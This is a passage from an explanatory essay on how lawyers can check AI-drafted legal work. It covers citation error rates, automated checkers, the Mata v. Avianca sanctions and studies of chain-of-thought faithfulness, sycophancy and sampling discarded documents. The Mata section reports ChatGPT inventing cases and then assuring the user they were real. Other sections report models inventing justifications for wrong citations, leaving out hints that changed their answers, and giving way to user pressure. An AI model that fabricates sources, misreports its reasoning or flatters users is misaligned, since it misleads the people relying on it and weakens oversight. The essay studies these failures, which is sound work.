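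This estimate of the errors is low because it excludes real cases that the models misdescribed, and it is a year old. The rise from 1.23% to 6.57% still shows that a lawyer cannot assume a newer model is safer than the one the firm tested.

The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. The typical case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited more than 500 times, compared with 105 for one GPT-4o model. Obscure cases may suit an argument better, but they take longer to check because the lawyer is less likely to know them and free databases are less likely to include them.

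### Automated citation checking

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI can do the checking. They took 1,000 excerpts from briefs that lawyers had filed in US federal appeal courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them: references to non-existent cases, wrong names, wrong page numbers, quotations with a word or two changed, and misstated holdings (a holding is the point of law that a court decided). They added 300 AI-generated statements of what a case had held, most of them wrong. They then had AI agents with access to CourtListener and the web check 390 of these 1,300 items.

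Anthropic's agent Claude Code, running on the model Opus 4.8, did best overall. It found 63% of the errors, and 76% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures and is high only if both are high, was 68.8%. A score of 100% would mean that it found every error and raised no false alarms.

A second agent, built on GPT-5, found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its flags were right. For every 100 errors in a set of briefs, it would catch 84 and raise about 120 false alarms, while Claude Code would catch 63 and raise about 20. A lawyer who fears a sanction might prefer the GPT-5 agent, but only if someone has time to rule out the false alarms.

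Access to sources made a large difference. Without searching, GPT-5 found 58% of the errors. When it could search, it caught 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misstated holdings, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. A fifth of the judgments the various agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

These results probably overstate how well the agents would do on full briefs, for two reasons. The researchers planted errors in half of the brief excerpts, far more than most briefs contain, and when errors are rarer, a larger share of the flags will be false. The excerpts were also short, with a median of two citations, yet the GPT-5 agent still ran out of its permitted 30 steps on 29.5% of the items. One brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

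*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) examines the fourth check, whether a case supports the proposition it is cited for. Verma gave 14 model configurations passages of legal text, each with the page or document it cited, and asked whether the source supported the claim. The models caught 93% to 100% of the errors when Verma substituted a different case. When Verma instead substituted a page from the same case that did not address the point in question, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

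In one example, a court opinion quoted an earlier decision as holding that "statements must be analyzed in context", but the page GPT-5 received was about casino competition in Atlantic City. GPT-5 approved the citation anyway and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something similar. About two-thirds of the errors GPT-5 missed came with an invented justification like this, which could persuade a lawyer who reads it but not the page.

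Many of the missed errors involved quotations, and in 92% of those the quoted words appeared nowhere on the page. An ordinary text search would have caught these instantly. A better design might use simple software to check quotations and a language model only to judge whether the page supports the claim.

Verma also told the models to look for quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. With these instructions, GPT-5 rejected more of both the wrong and the sound citations in briefs. It caught 91% of the wrong pages, up from 77%, but wrongly rejected 23% of the sound citations, up from 14%. A wrong page number is also only a stand-in for the more damaging errors lawyers worry about, such as citing a case that decides the opposite of what the brief claims.

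A model can also fail when no suitable authority is available. Demir took passages from court opinions, removed the description of what a cited case had held, and asked models to choose the missing description from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, the right description was not on the list and the correct choice was "none". Six generative models, which write text, still chose a description in 38% to 86% of those items. The most cautious model in the study, which returns probabilities instead of text, chose one in 30% of them, but it also rejected the right description in 26% of the items that included it.

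The generative models in this test were mostly small and cheap, and Demir ran them with little or no reasoning, so larger ones may make fewer mistakes. Price is hardly an obstacle, since the most expensive model cost 66 cents per 1,000 questions. When Demir accepted that model's answer only if a second model agreed, its wrong citations fell by half. The disputed items went to a person, whose time is the main expense of such a system.

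### How well people catch errors

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports the best-known recent experiments on human checking, though they did not recruit lawyers. Shaw and Nave gave people seven short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and let them consult a chatbot. They had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting one on others. They call the result "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny.

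In the first experiment, 359 people took part at a university laboratory. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. People who consulted it accepted 93% of its right answers but rejected only 20% of its wrong ones, so they relied on it far too much when it was wrong. They were also more confident than those working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

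Shaw and Nave then tested whether people would do better with a reason to be careful. In an online experiment with 450 participants, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without money or feedback. It also accepted slightly more of the right answers, so people were better at telling right from wrong answers, not just more suspicious. But they still followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers.

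The experiment did not separate the effect of money from the effect of feedback, so its result is hard to apply to lawyers. Lawyers have much more than 20 cents at stake, but they rarely get quick feedback. A false citation may not come to light for months, if ever.

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a second experiment, in which incentives alone helped less. The researchers deliberately used a model that was usually wrong on their questions. Paying for correct answers raised AI users' accuracy from 9% to 16%, while people without AI reached 27%. The article does not describe these participants as lawyers either.

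There is good reason to expect lawyers to do better than this, because they can look up the case. Shaw and Nave's participants had to solve the puzzle themselves to find out whether the chatbot was wrong, and the online participants were not supposed to use outside help. The experiments are therefore poor evidence about the first two checks, which require little reasoning once the judgment is open. They are more relevant to whether a lawyer opens it at all, and to the check for support, where a fluent summary may shape how the lawyer reads the decision.

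The closest thing to a test of legal professionals is a small exercise by Verma. Three legal analysts with litigation experience judged whether citations were on point, using 23 from court opinions and 23 from briefs, some of which Verma had altered. Their answers matched the expected ones 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Some of the mismatches may be faults in the expected answers, and the analysts knew they were judging citations. A lawyer reading a finished brief the night before a deadline lacks that focus and perhaps the time. Liu and colleagues report that lawyers have told courts they did not check carefully because they lacked time.

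Those researchers also found more than ten citation mistakes by human lawyers in the original appeal briefs. The mistakes were only typing errors, but whatever checking the lawyers did before filing had missed them.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* surveyed 380 law students in India, and those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. The survey did not test whether they could find an error. Verma cites earlier work suggesting that AI makes lawyers more productive if they use it judiciously and under supervision, but producing work faster is a different skill from catching mistakes in it. Researchers could test this second skill directly by giving lawyers a law database, a realistic deadline and AI-written briefs with planted errors, then counting the errors that remained.

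### The verification-value paradox

If the lawyer has to check everything, AI may save little time. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that AI's efficiency gains bring a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so its net value to lawyers is often negligible. His reasons are that the models have no connection to reality, that nobody can see how they reach their answers, and that lawyers have an overriding duty not to mislead the court. He presents the paradox as a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

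Checking an agent's work could take up all the time it saves, as these invented but plausible numbers illustrate. Suppose an agent drafts a brief with 40 citations and saves the lawyer 6 hours. Checking each citation takes 8 minutes, or about 5.3 hours in total, so the lawyer gains only 40 minutes. If two citations are wrong and each takes half an hour to replace, the lawyer loses 20 minutes overall. Even with no errors, the gain disappears if each check takes 9 minutes.

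The result depends on what the 6 hours include. A careful lawyer who writes a brief without AI also reads the cases. If the 6 hours cover both the writing and that reading, the calculation is right, because the lawyer still has to do most of the reading to check the draft. If they cover only the writing, the full 6 hours are a gain, because the lawyer would have read the 40 cases anyway and checking adds no time. The paradox is strongest for lawyers who used to work from cases they already knew and now receive drafts full of unfamiliar ones.

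Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's reply, argues that Yuvaraj has no new empirical evidence and that lawyers adopt AI only for particular parts of a file. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly reports that checking is light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work. Both points limit the paradox without refuting it. A lawyer can check an AI first draft of a routine letter by reading it once, but a brief with 40 citations is the kind of work Yuvaraj has in mind.

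The paradox also fails when an answer is hard to find but easy to confirm. A lawyer might spend half a day looking for a decision that treats a chat message as written notice. If an agent suggests one, the lawyer can read it in 8 minutes, and a bad suggestion wastes only those 8 minutes. Even a lawyer who spends all the saved time on checking may end up with a better brief, since the AI products in the Vals AI test scored higher than lawyers working alone.

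LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* reports that Yuvaraj does not see automated checkers as a solution, because they may share the faults of the systems they check. The invented justifications in Verma's test are evidence for his view when the task is to check whether a source supports a claim, but simple software can find invented cases and altered quotations.

A lawyer's own hours are only part of the time that checking takes. When the filer does not check, opponents, law clerks and judges have to. Cheaper drafting may also lead to more and longer filings. Liu and colleagues expect this to increase the total burden of checking even if the error rate falls.

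### Errors that survive the check

A lawyer who does all this checking will still miss some errors. Suppose that each of the 40 citations has a 5% chance of being wrong and that the reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones. Each citation then has a 1% chance of being wrong and getting through (20% of 5%). The chance that no errors get through is 0.99^40, or about 67%, so the chance that at least one does is about 33%. Without any check, the chance of at least one error would be 87%. To bring it below 5%, the reviewer would have to catch more than 97% of the errors.

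The 5% is close to the rate Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1. The 80% is an assumption, since no one has measured it for practising lawyers under realistic conditions. It would surely be higher for invented cases than for subtle misreadings.

The same arithmetic can compare ways of using an automated checker. In Verma's test, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning had one of the better results, catching 82% of the wrong pages in briefs and wrongly flagging 14% of the sound citations. If those rates held for every kind of error, it would flag about seven of the 40 citations. The table assumes that the lawyer spends 8 minutes on each case and, in the last row, that a second look settles every flag correctly.

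| How the lawyer checks | Reading time | Chance that at least one error survives |
|---|---|---|
| No check | None | 87% |
| Reads all 40 cases | 5 hours 20 minutes | 33% |
| Reads only the cases that the software flags | About 1 hour | 50% |
| Reads all 40, then rereads the flagged ones | About 6 hours 15 minutes | 7% |

The software saves more than four hours when used as a filter, but it leaves more errors in the brief. Using it as a second reader makes the brief much safer but takes slightly more than the six hours AI saved. A firm that wants both speed and safety would need a better checker than the one in this example.

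All these percentages depend on errors being independent: one wrong citation must not make the next more likely to be wrong, and missing one error must not make the reviewer more likely to miss another. Neither assumption is realistic. In *Noland*, 21 of 23 quotations were false, so errors can cluster in one brief. Suppose that one brief in ten has 20 wrong citations and the other nine have none. The average error rate is still 5%, but the chance that a given brief contains an error after review falls from 33% to about 10%. About four errors would remain in the bad brief, although a reviewer who had found 16 would presumably stop trusting the other citations.

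Reviewers also vary. If four out of five catch every error and the fifth, like the lawyers in *Withers*, never opens a case, the average catch rate is again 80%, but the chance of a surviving error is about 17%, all of it from the fifth reviewer. A firm with that problem would gain more from making sure the fifth reviewer reads the cases than from training the other four.

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt independence. It uses a simplified mathematical model of how a language model weighs earlier text when choosing what to write next. In a simulation of the brief in *Mata*, the program repeats the facts, produces six pieces of sound legal analysis, and then switches to an invented case. The switch happens because the unsettled legal question in the prompt keeps pulling the text towards a point for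 which no real authority exists.

The researchers chose the numbers that represent each kind of content, and a real model is far more complicated, so the simulation shows that fabrication could follow a run of good work but not how often it does. If the pattern is common, checking only the first few pages would be worse than not checking at all, because the sound opening would make the lawyer trust the rest. Restrepo and colleagues also expect fabrication to be most likely where the law is unsettled and precedents are few. In the memo on late deliveries, the citations on whether a chat message counts as writing would then be more likely to be fabricated than those on the general purpose of notice clauses, so a lawyer who is short of time should read the chat message citations first.

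## Asking the agent to explain its reasoning

Reading the cited cases won't show the buyer's lawyers how the agent chose 60 documents out of 100,000. They could ask the agent, which will list its criteria, reasons and doubts within seconds. Litigators already know how to ask questions, but the agent's answers can be as unreliable as the memo.

### Losey's five techniques

*Cross-Examine Your AI* (December 2025), by the now-retired American litigator Ralph Losey, adapts courtroom questioning to AI. Losey compares an AI system to an expert who advises a lawyer in private. The expert's mistakes do no harm while the advice stays private, but the lawyer should question the expert hard before using the opinion in a filing.

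Losey's first technique is to ask the agent for the basis of its opinion: each step of its reasoning, its assumptions and authorities, and a confidence rating. The buyer's lawyers might ask what the agent counted as notice when it selected documents. If it answered that it kept letters and emails to the supplier that mention delay and left out chat messages, the lawyers would see at once that this is too narrow, because it excludes the plant manager's message. It would not help them to hear that the agent reviewed every document carefully for relevance, since it could write that about any selection.

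He also tells lawyers to ask about uncertainty, for instance what missing information might affect the model's conclusion and which assumption is weakest. In the notice dispute, it would help to learn that 300 scanned letters had no searchable text, or that the memo assumes the latest version of the contract in the files is the signed one. A general warning that the results may be incomplete and that a lawyer should review them would not help.

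Losey has lawyers ask for the strongest argument against the conclusion, to counter models' tendency to agree with the user. If the memo treats an email to the salesman as valid notice, a good counterargument would quote a clause that requires notice to the supplier's head office. A reply that the supplier may dispute whether the notice was sufficient adds nothing, since that is what the case is about.

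The fourth technique tests consistency. The lawyer asks for the same analysis in a different structure and looks for contradictions. The memo might say that the buyer sent notice on a Friday, while a timeline of the same events lists only an internal email proposing to send it. That contradiction would lead the lawyer to the misread email. But if the agent repeated the misreading in both versions, they would match.

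Losey's last technique is to read every cited case and confirm every important fact. This is ordinary verification outside the tool, so even Losey, the leading advocate of questioning AI, does not offer questioning as a replacement for checking.

He claims that hallucinations "collapse under even moderate questioning" and gives three hypothetical examples. In the first, an AI system reports that an employee probably has no relevant emails. When the lawyer asks what it assumed, it replies that it relied on a generic picture of how companies work. The lawyer knows that engineers at this company negotiate with customers, and so catches the error. In the second, the system reveals that it guessed the order of two meetings. In the third, it rereads a contract and reverses its view of which paragraph governs termination.

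Losey presents no test data, and his examples assume the point in dispute. In the first two, the system correctly reports where its answer came from, and in the third, its second reading is better than its first. The examples show what lawyers could gain if the answers were reliable.

### Mata v. Avianca: asking whether a case is real

*Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes how a lawyer in *Mata* asked ChatGPT a direct question and got a false answer. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on airline liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing.

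Schwartz's firm had limited access to federal cases in its research database, so he turned to ChatGPT. He first told it to argue his position, and it did so without citing any cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases. Judge Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up".

A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting document and filed it on 1 March 2023 without reading any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of them. The judge ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and on 25 April he and his colleague filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. The excerpt from *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese and then becomes a claim by Anish Varghese, whom the airline had refused to let board. The judge called its legal analysis "gibberish".

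In May, Schwartz gave the court screenshots of a chat in which he asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and whether the other cases were fake. ChatGPT answered that the cases were real and available in the main legal databases.

It is unclear when Schwartz questioned ChatGPT. His May affidavit strongly suggested that he had done so before one of the two filings and that the answers had misled him. In June he declared that he had asked only after Judge Castel threatened sanctions on 4 May, and that the reply confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was unreliable. Castel found that these shifting accounts damaged Schwartz's credibility and supported a finding of bad faith. The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000, according to the published report of *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*.

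Schwartz also testified that he had looked for the full text of *Varghese*, failed to find it and cited it anyway. Schwartz's case is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot's assurance caused a lawyer to file false citations. It does provide good evidence that a model can confirm a citation it made up when a user asks about it directly.

Schwartz's earlier prompts also count against Losey's claim. He asked for authorities and holdings, which is close to Losey's first technique, and each request produced more false material. ChatGPT in early 2023 answered without retrieving sources, whereas a current research tool could link to the judgment. Even then, the lawyer would learn something only by opening the link, not from the tool answering "yes".

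### Stated reasoning and its causes

If the buyer's lawyers ask why the agent dropped the email headed "Thursday lunch", the model predicts text that would suit the question rather than looking up the reason. The answer can draw on the agent's search commands and results if they are still in the model's input, but the calculations that gave the email a low rank left no such text. The model could easily reply that the email seemed to be about lunch, which is plausible whether or not the subject line affected its rank.

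Reasoning models write out their working before they give an answer, and some products show this text to the user. This text looks like better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. Researchers call it faithful if it reports the factors that influenced the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should mention it. Chen and colleagues used this method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

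Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 41,832 runs, the hints changed 10,276 answers. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Model size, measured by the number of active parameters, explained almost none of the difference.

The rate also depended on the hint. The models acknowledged an answer key from unauthorized access 79.4% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the professor's opinion. The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, when the hint was that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. That last result is relevant to Losey's consistency test because an agent restating its analysis can see its earlier version. It may follow that version while presenting the restatement as a fresh look at the evidence.

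These percentages are only rough measures of honesty. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice that of Chen and colleagues. He suggests the gap may be due to his more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and updates to the model. Classifying the same responses a second way also raised his overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. Even so, in both studies a substantial share of the reasoning left out something that had changed the answer.

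A reader also cannot spot these cases by the length of the explanation. Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer, but Young found no consistent relationship between length and faithfulness across the 12 models he tested.

Lawyers who see only the final answer have even less evidence of what influenced it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor". In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases in which a model followed a hint, those words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. In another 11.8%, they appeared in neither. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B referred to the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 answers.

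This comparison may be unfair because the models had to choose an option and nobody asked them what had influenced the choice. A model that leaves the professor's opinion out of a short answer might well mention it if asked directly. Young's experiments measured what models mention without being asked, so they do not show how well Losey's questions would work. Researchers could test this by planting hints and then asking the models about them.

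Other research suggests that some reasoning deserves more trust than the rest. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites earlier work finding that reasoning models are more faithful than other models but far from perfect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, and can be "performative" when the model has already settled on an answer. By this logic, the steps an agent writes out to count 30 days from a delivery date may fairly reflect how it got the result. Its stated reason for dropping one email out of thousands is more doubtful, because a model can make that judgement without working anything out in writing.

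*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, reports that models sometimes correct a mistake internally without changing the written steps, so the conclusion can be right even though the written argument is wrong. A lawyer who found the flaw might then reject a sound conclusion. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is less monitorable, meaning that its written reasoning is a less useful guide to its behaviour.

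### Challenging an answer

Losey expects models to become more accurate under pressure, but early research found the opposite. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports that in the FlipFlop experiment by Laban and colleagues, models reversed about 46% of their answers when simply asked "are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by 17% on average. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

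More recent results are mixed. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave four small models multiple-choice questions and then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When the models could reply in several paragraphs, they abandoned 3.6% to 19.7% of their right answers and corrected 33.7% to 49.6% of their wrong ones.

The challenge's overall effect on accuracy depends on how often the model was right at the start. If *a* is the share of answers that were right before the challenge, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and *k* the share of right answers that it abandons, then accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*. Accuracy improves only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*).

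One model, Qwen3-4B, answered 66% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly. When challenged, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. It gained 14.7 points from the corrections (34% × 43.2%) and lost 9.0 points from the abandoned answers (66% × 13.6%), so its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. At these rates, a challenge lowers the accuracy of any tool that starts above 76%. A tool that started at 90% would lose about 8 points.

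A model that is right more often may also be less likely to abandon a right answer. On an easier set of science questions, Qwen3-4B started at 85.9% accuracy and abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers, so its accuracy still rose by 3.9 points. Lawyers cannot calculate the break-even point for their own tool because they don't have its rates for the kind of question they are asking.

When Qwen3-4B had room for only a few sentences, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers to the general-knowledge questions, compared with 43.2% when it could reply at greater length, and the short replies did not improve its accuracy. A lawyer who challenges an agent should therefore let it work through the problem again rather than ask for a yes or no.

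The lawyer should also ignore apologies. Another model in the study, OLMo-2 7B, began about 80% of its full replies to the general-knowledge questions with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found that repeating a question almost never corrected a wrong answer. The questions required short factual answers and were not multiple choice. The main test used 81 questions that one model had answered wrongly twice. Repeating the question up to the fifth turn of the conversation corrected two of these answers, and asking it in a new chat corrected none. Stating the correct answer corrected 75% to 95% of them, depending on the phrasing.

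The difference between Lee's and Tran's results probably comes from the tasks. Reasoning can help a model answer a multiple-choice question because the right answer is on the page, but it can't supply a fact the model lacks. An agent reconsidering whether a chat message satisfies a clause it has been given is therefore closer to Lee's models, while one asked to name a legal decision on the point, with no database to search, is closer to Tran's.

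Tran's models also followed wrong answers that the user suggested. This matters for litigators, who learn to cross-examine with leading questions. If a lawyer asks the agent to confirm that the buyer gave notice on 3 March, the model may adopt the answer the lawyer hopes for. The lawyer can avoid this by asking for the date of notice and the document that proves it.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested 11 challenges, from "Are you sure?" to an order to correct the answer immediately, and found that the model was more likely to give in to the more aggressive ones.

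Losey advises lawyers to instruct the model to put truth before agreement. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested such an instruction on questions where the user stated a false belief. The instruction raised the Qwen model's share of correct answers by at most 7.2 percentage points. In Lee's study, telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect, but Lee tested this only with short replies.

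Asking the agent how confident it is has a similar weakness. When Tran allowed "I don't know" as an answer, the model gave it on 94% of the questions it kept getting wrong, but also on 62% of those it kept getting right. A lawyer who discarded every answer the model marked as uncertain would lose most of the correct ones. The model's stated confidence also fell as the conversation went on, even while its accuracy was steady or rising.

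All these experiments used general questions, and Lee's and Tran's models were mostly much smaller than those in commercial legal products, so the percentages will not carry over to legal work. The basic problem is more likely to carry over: a lawyer who sees an answer change cannot tell without checking whether the change corrects an error or is only a reaction to being questioned.

### Asking for criticism

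A model that defers to the user will also find faults when asked for them. In *Hallucinated scepticism*, an article for the Australian magazine Lawyers Weekly, Guttenbeil (2026) describes giving AI strong documents and asking it to criticise them harshly. "Almost every time", Guttenbeil writes, the AI invents weaknesses instead of finding real ones, and its critique turns out, when pressed, only to look rigorous. This is one practitioner's experience without data, but it fits the evidence on sycophancy, because a request for weaknesses implies that there are some.

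Losey's request for the opposing argument has the same risk. If the buyer's lawyers ask how the supplier will attack their memo, they will get a list of attacks even if the memo is sound. An inexperienced lawyer might then drop a good argument. The list can still be useful, because a lawyer can judge a legal argument on its merits. If the agent objects that the contract requires notice to the head office, the lawyers can check the contract.

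Some lawyers might ask a second AI system to review the first one's explanation. This is safer if the second system reaches its own view before seeing the explanation, because a fluent argument that might mislead a lawyer can also mislead another model. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models exercises together with wrong suggestions, in three forms. Performance fell by 34% on average when the suggestion came with a justification that another model had written for its own wrong answer, compared with 11% and 7% for the other two forms.

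### What explanations do to the reader

An explanation can do harm even if the lawyer never acts on its details, because it makes the answer more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 308 American adults. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI system. Half of the system's replies were wrong. Replies came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

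The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct. They asked about both the right answer and the wrong answer to each of 12 questions, and ChatGPT gave an explanation every time. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI system.

| What came with the answer | Agreement when the AI was right | Agreement when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
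| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Most people get these questions wrong, which is why participants who saw only an answer agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, so only sources improved appropriate reliance. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of their protection against wrong answers.

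Links to sources helped, but participants clicked on one in only about a quarter of the cases where they had one, and 189 of the 308 never did. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. People who choose to click may be more careful in general, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the AI was right, they wanted to ask one 71.4% of the time if it gave neither an explanation nor sources, but only 28.2% of the time if it gave an explanation. The figures were almost the same when the AI was wrong. A lawyer who gets a fluent answer may therefore see no need to ask another question.

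The study does support Losey's interest in contradictions. Participants agreed with 83.3% of the wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. One explanation stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil but gave population figures that put the share at about half. However, nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained no contradiction, so a reader who relied on contradictions to spot wrong answers would have missed most of them.

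Kim and colleagues also ran a smaller study that comes closer to asking an agent to explain its reasoning. Sixteen people each used ChatGPT to answer three questions, including questions on health or law such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. They then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 repeated tasks and corrected a wrong answer in the other three. Their confidence rose in 19 tasks and fell in eight.

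Questioning ChatGPT caused no new errors, corrected a few existing ones and more often raised people's confidence than lowered it. Sixteen people are too few to establish any of this, and the researchers present the numbers only as context. Neither study tested lawyers, and both used the mid-2024 version of ChatGPT. Participants also could not do their own research, though they had checked ChatGPT's sources in seven of the 11 cases where they avoided its errors.

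### Questions whose answers lawyers can check

Questioning the agent is still worth the few minutes it takes. If the agent replies that it looked only for letters and emails, the lawyers learn that their instructions may have been too narrow. They can then order a search of the chat messages, which might turn up the plant manager's message. This second search is useful whether or not the agent described its first one truthfully.

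Tran's results suggest how to run that second search. Tran gave four models one retrieved sentence for each question they kept getting wrong. A sentence that contained the correct answer corrected 67% to 76% of the errors, while one without it corrected at most 16%. If the same holds for documents, the buyer's lawyers will gain more by giving the agent the folder of chat messages than by asking it to think harder about the emails.

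Questions can also turn a vague memo into claims that someone can verify. "The buyer gave timely notice" is hard to check, but if the lawyers ask for the date, sender, recipient and document, they can check the answers against one email. Losey's question about which dates in a timeline are certain is useful in the same way, provided the lawyers also check the dates that the agent calls certain.

Reasons are harder to check than facts, but lawyers can sometimes test them by experiment. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more consistent, describes a method in which researchers change the factor given as decisive in a model's explanation and see whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. Suppose the agent's stated reason for dropping the "Thursday lunch" email is its subject line. The lawyers can copy the email, change the subject to "Missing parts" and run the selection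 again. If the agent still drops it, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete.

If the agent keeps the altered email, the subject line mattered, though other factors may have mattered too. The lawyers should run both versions several times, since a model can give different results on identical input. This takes too long for thousands of documents but is feasible for a few that the lawyers already know are important.

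The lawyers have nothing to compare other answers with. The table groups some questions from the notice dispute by what the lawyers could use to check the reply.

| Question to the agent | What the lawyers can check the answer against |
|---|---|
| Which clause sets the notice period? | The signed contract |
| Which document shows that the buyer gave notice? | The document itself |
| Which folders did you search? | The action log, if the tool keeps one |
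| Why did you drop this email? | Repeated runs with an altered copy, which test the reason only in part |
| How confident are you? | Nothing in a single case, only a record of how often similar ratings proved right |
| Is this case real? | A law database, which the lawyers could have searched without asking |
| Did you miss anything important? | Nothing in the conversation, though a sample of the discarded documents would help |

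The lawyers most want an answer to the last question. If the agent names a folder it did not search, they can search it. But if it says it missed nothing, they learn nothing new, because an agent that never opened the chat messages could give the same answer as one that read them all.

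## Finding what the agent left out

A lawyer who has only the memo cannot tell whether the plant manager never sent his chat message or the agent left it out, because the memo would read the same either way. This is why Williams claims that only redoing the work can reveal an omission. He is right that lawyers need information from outside the output, but getting some of that information takes much less work than repeating the whole job. Williams's own example is what a New York judge calls "jurisdictional slippage", in which AI-generated filings ignore the appeal court whose decisions bind the judge. A lawyer who knows which court that is can check in a minute whether the filing cites its decisions.

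### Checks that cost less than redoing the work

Suppose the supplier has demanded all the buyer's documents about the late deliveries, a much wider category than documents about notice. The agent goes through the 100,000 documents and selects 10,000. The buyer's lawyers read those and find that 8,000 are relevant. They now want to know how many of the 90,000 discarded documents are relevant.

The easiest check is to compare the list of files the lawyers received with the list of files the software processed. If 2,400 files are missing from the second list, the agent never read them, perhaps because they are scanned letters, locked spreadsheets or voice messages. A person can review them instead. The comparison cannot reveal documents that the agent read and misjudged, or messages on a former employee's phone that nobody collected.

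The lawyers can also run a second search without looking at the agent's results. Any relevant document that only the second search finds is one the agent missed, and the overlap between the two searches gives a rough estimate of how much the agent found overall. If the second search finds 500 relevant documents and the agent had selected 450 of them, the agent probably found about 90% of all the relevant documents. This estimate assumes that the two searches don't tend to miss the same documents. If both look for words like "delay" and "late", both will miss a chat message saying that the production line has been down since Tuesday, and the 90% estimate will be too high. The second search should therefore differ from the first as much as possible. For example, someone could read everything the plant manager wrote in the week production stopped.

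A third check uses documents the lawyers already know to be relevant. They leave 50 of these in the collection, don't mention them to the agent, and count how many it selects. If it selects 45, the estimate is again 90%, but with so few documents the true figure could be between about 78% and 97%. Known documents also tend to be easier to find, since somebody has already found them. The lawyers could plant invented documents that are harder to find, such as a message that describes a missing delivery without using any obvious word for it. They would have to remove every invented document before giving the supplier anything.

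### Sampling what the agent discarded

A random sample doesn't depend on anyone's idea of where to look. The lawyers draw 1,500 of the 90,000 discarded documents at random, read them all and find 15 that are relevant. From this they can calculate how well the agent did:

- The elusion rate is 15/1,500, or 1%.
- One percent of 90,000 is 900, so the agent missed about 900 relevant documents.
- The collection therefore holds about 8,900 relevant documents, the 8,000 it found and the 900 it missed.
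- Recall is 8,000/8,900, or about 90%.

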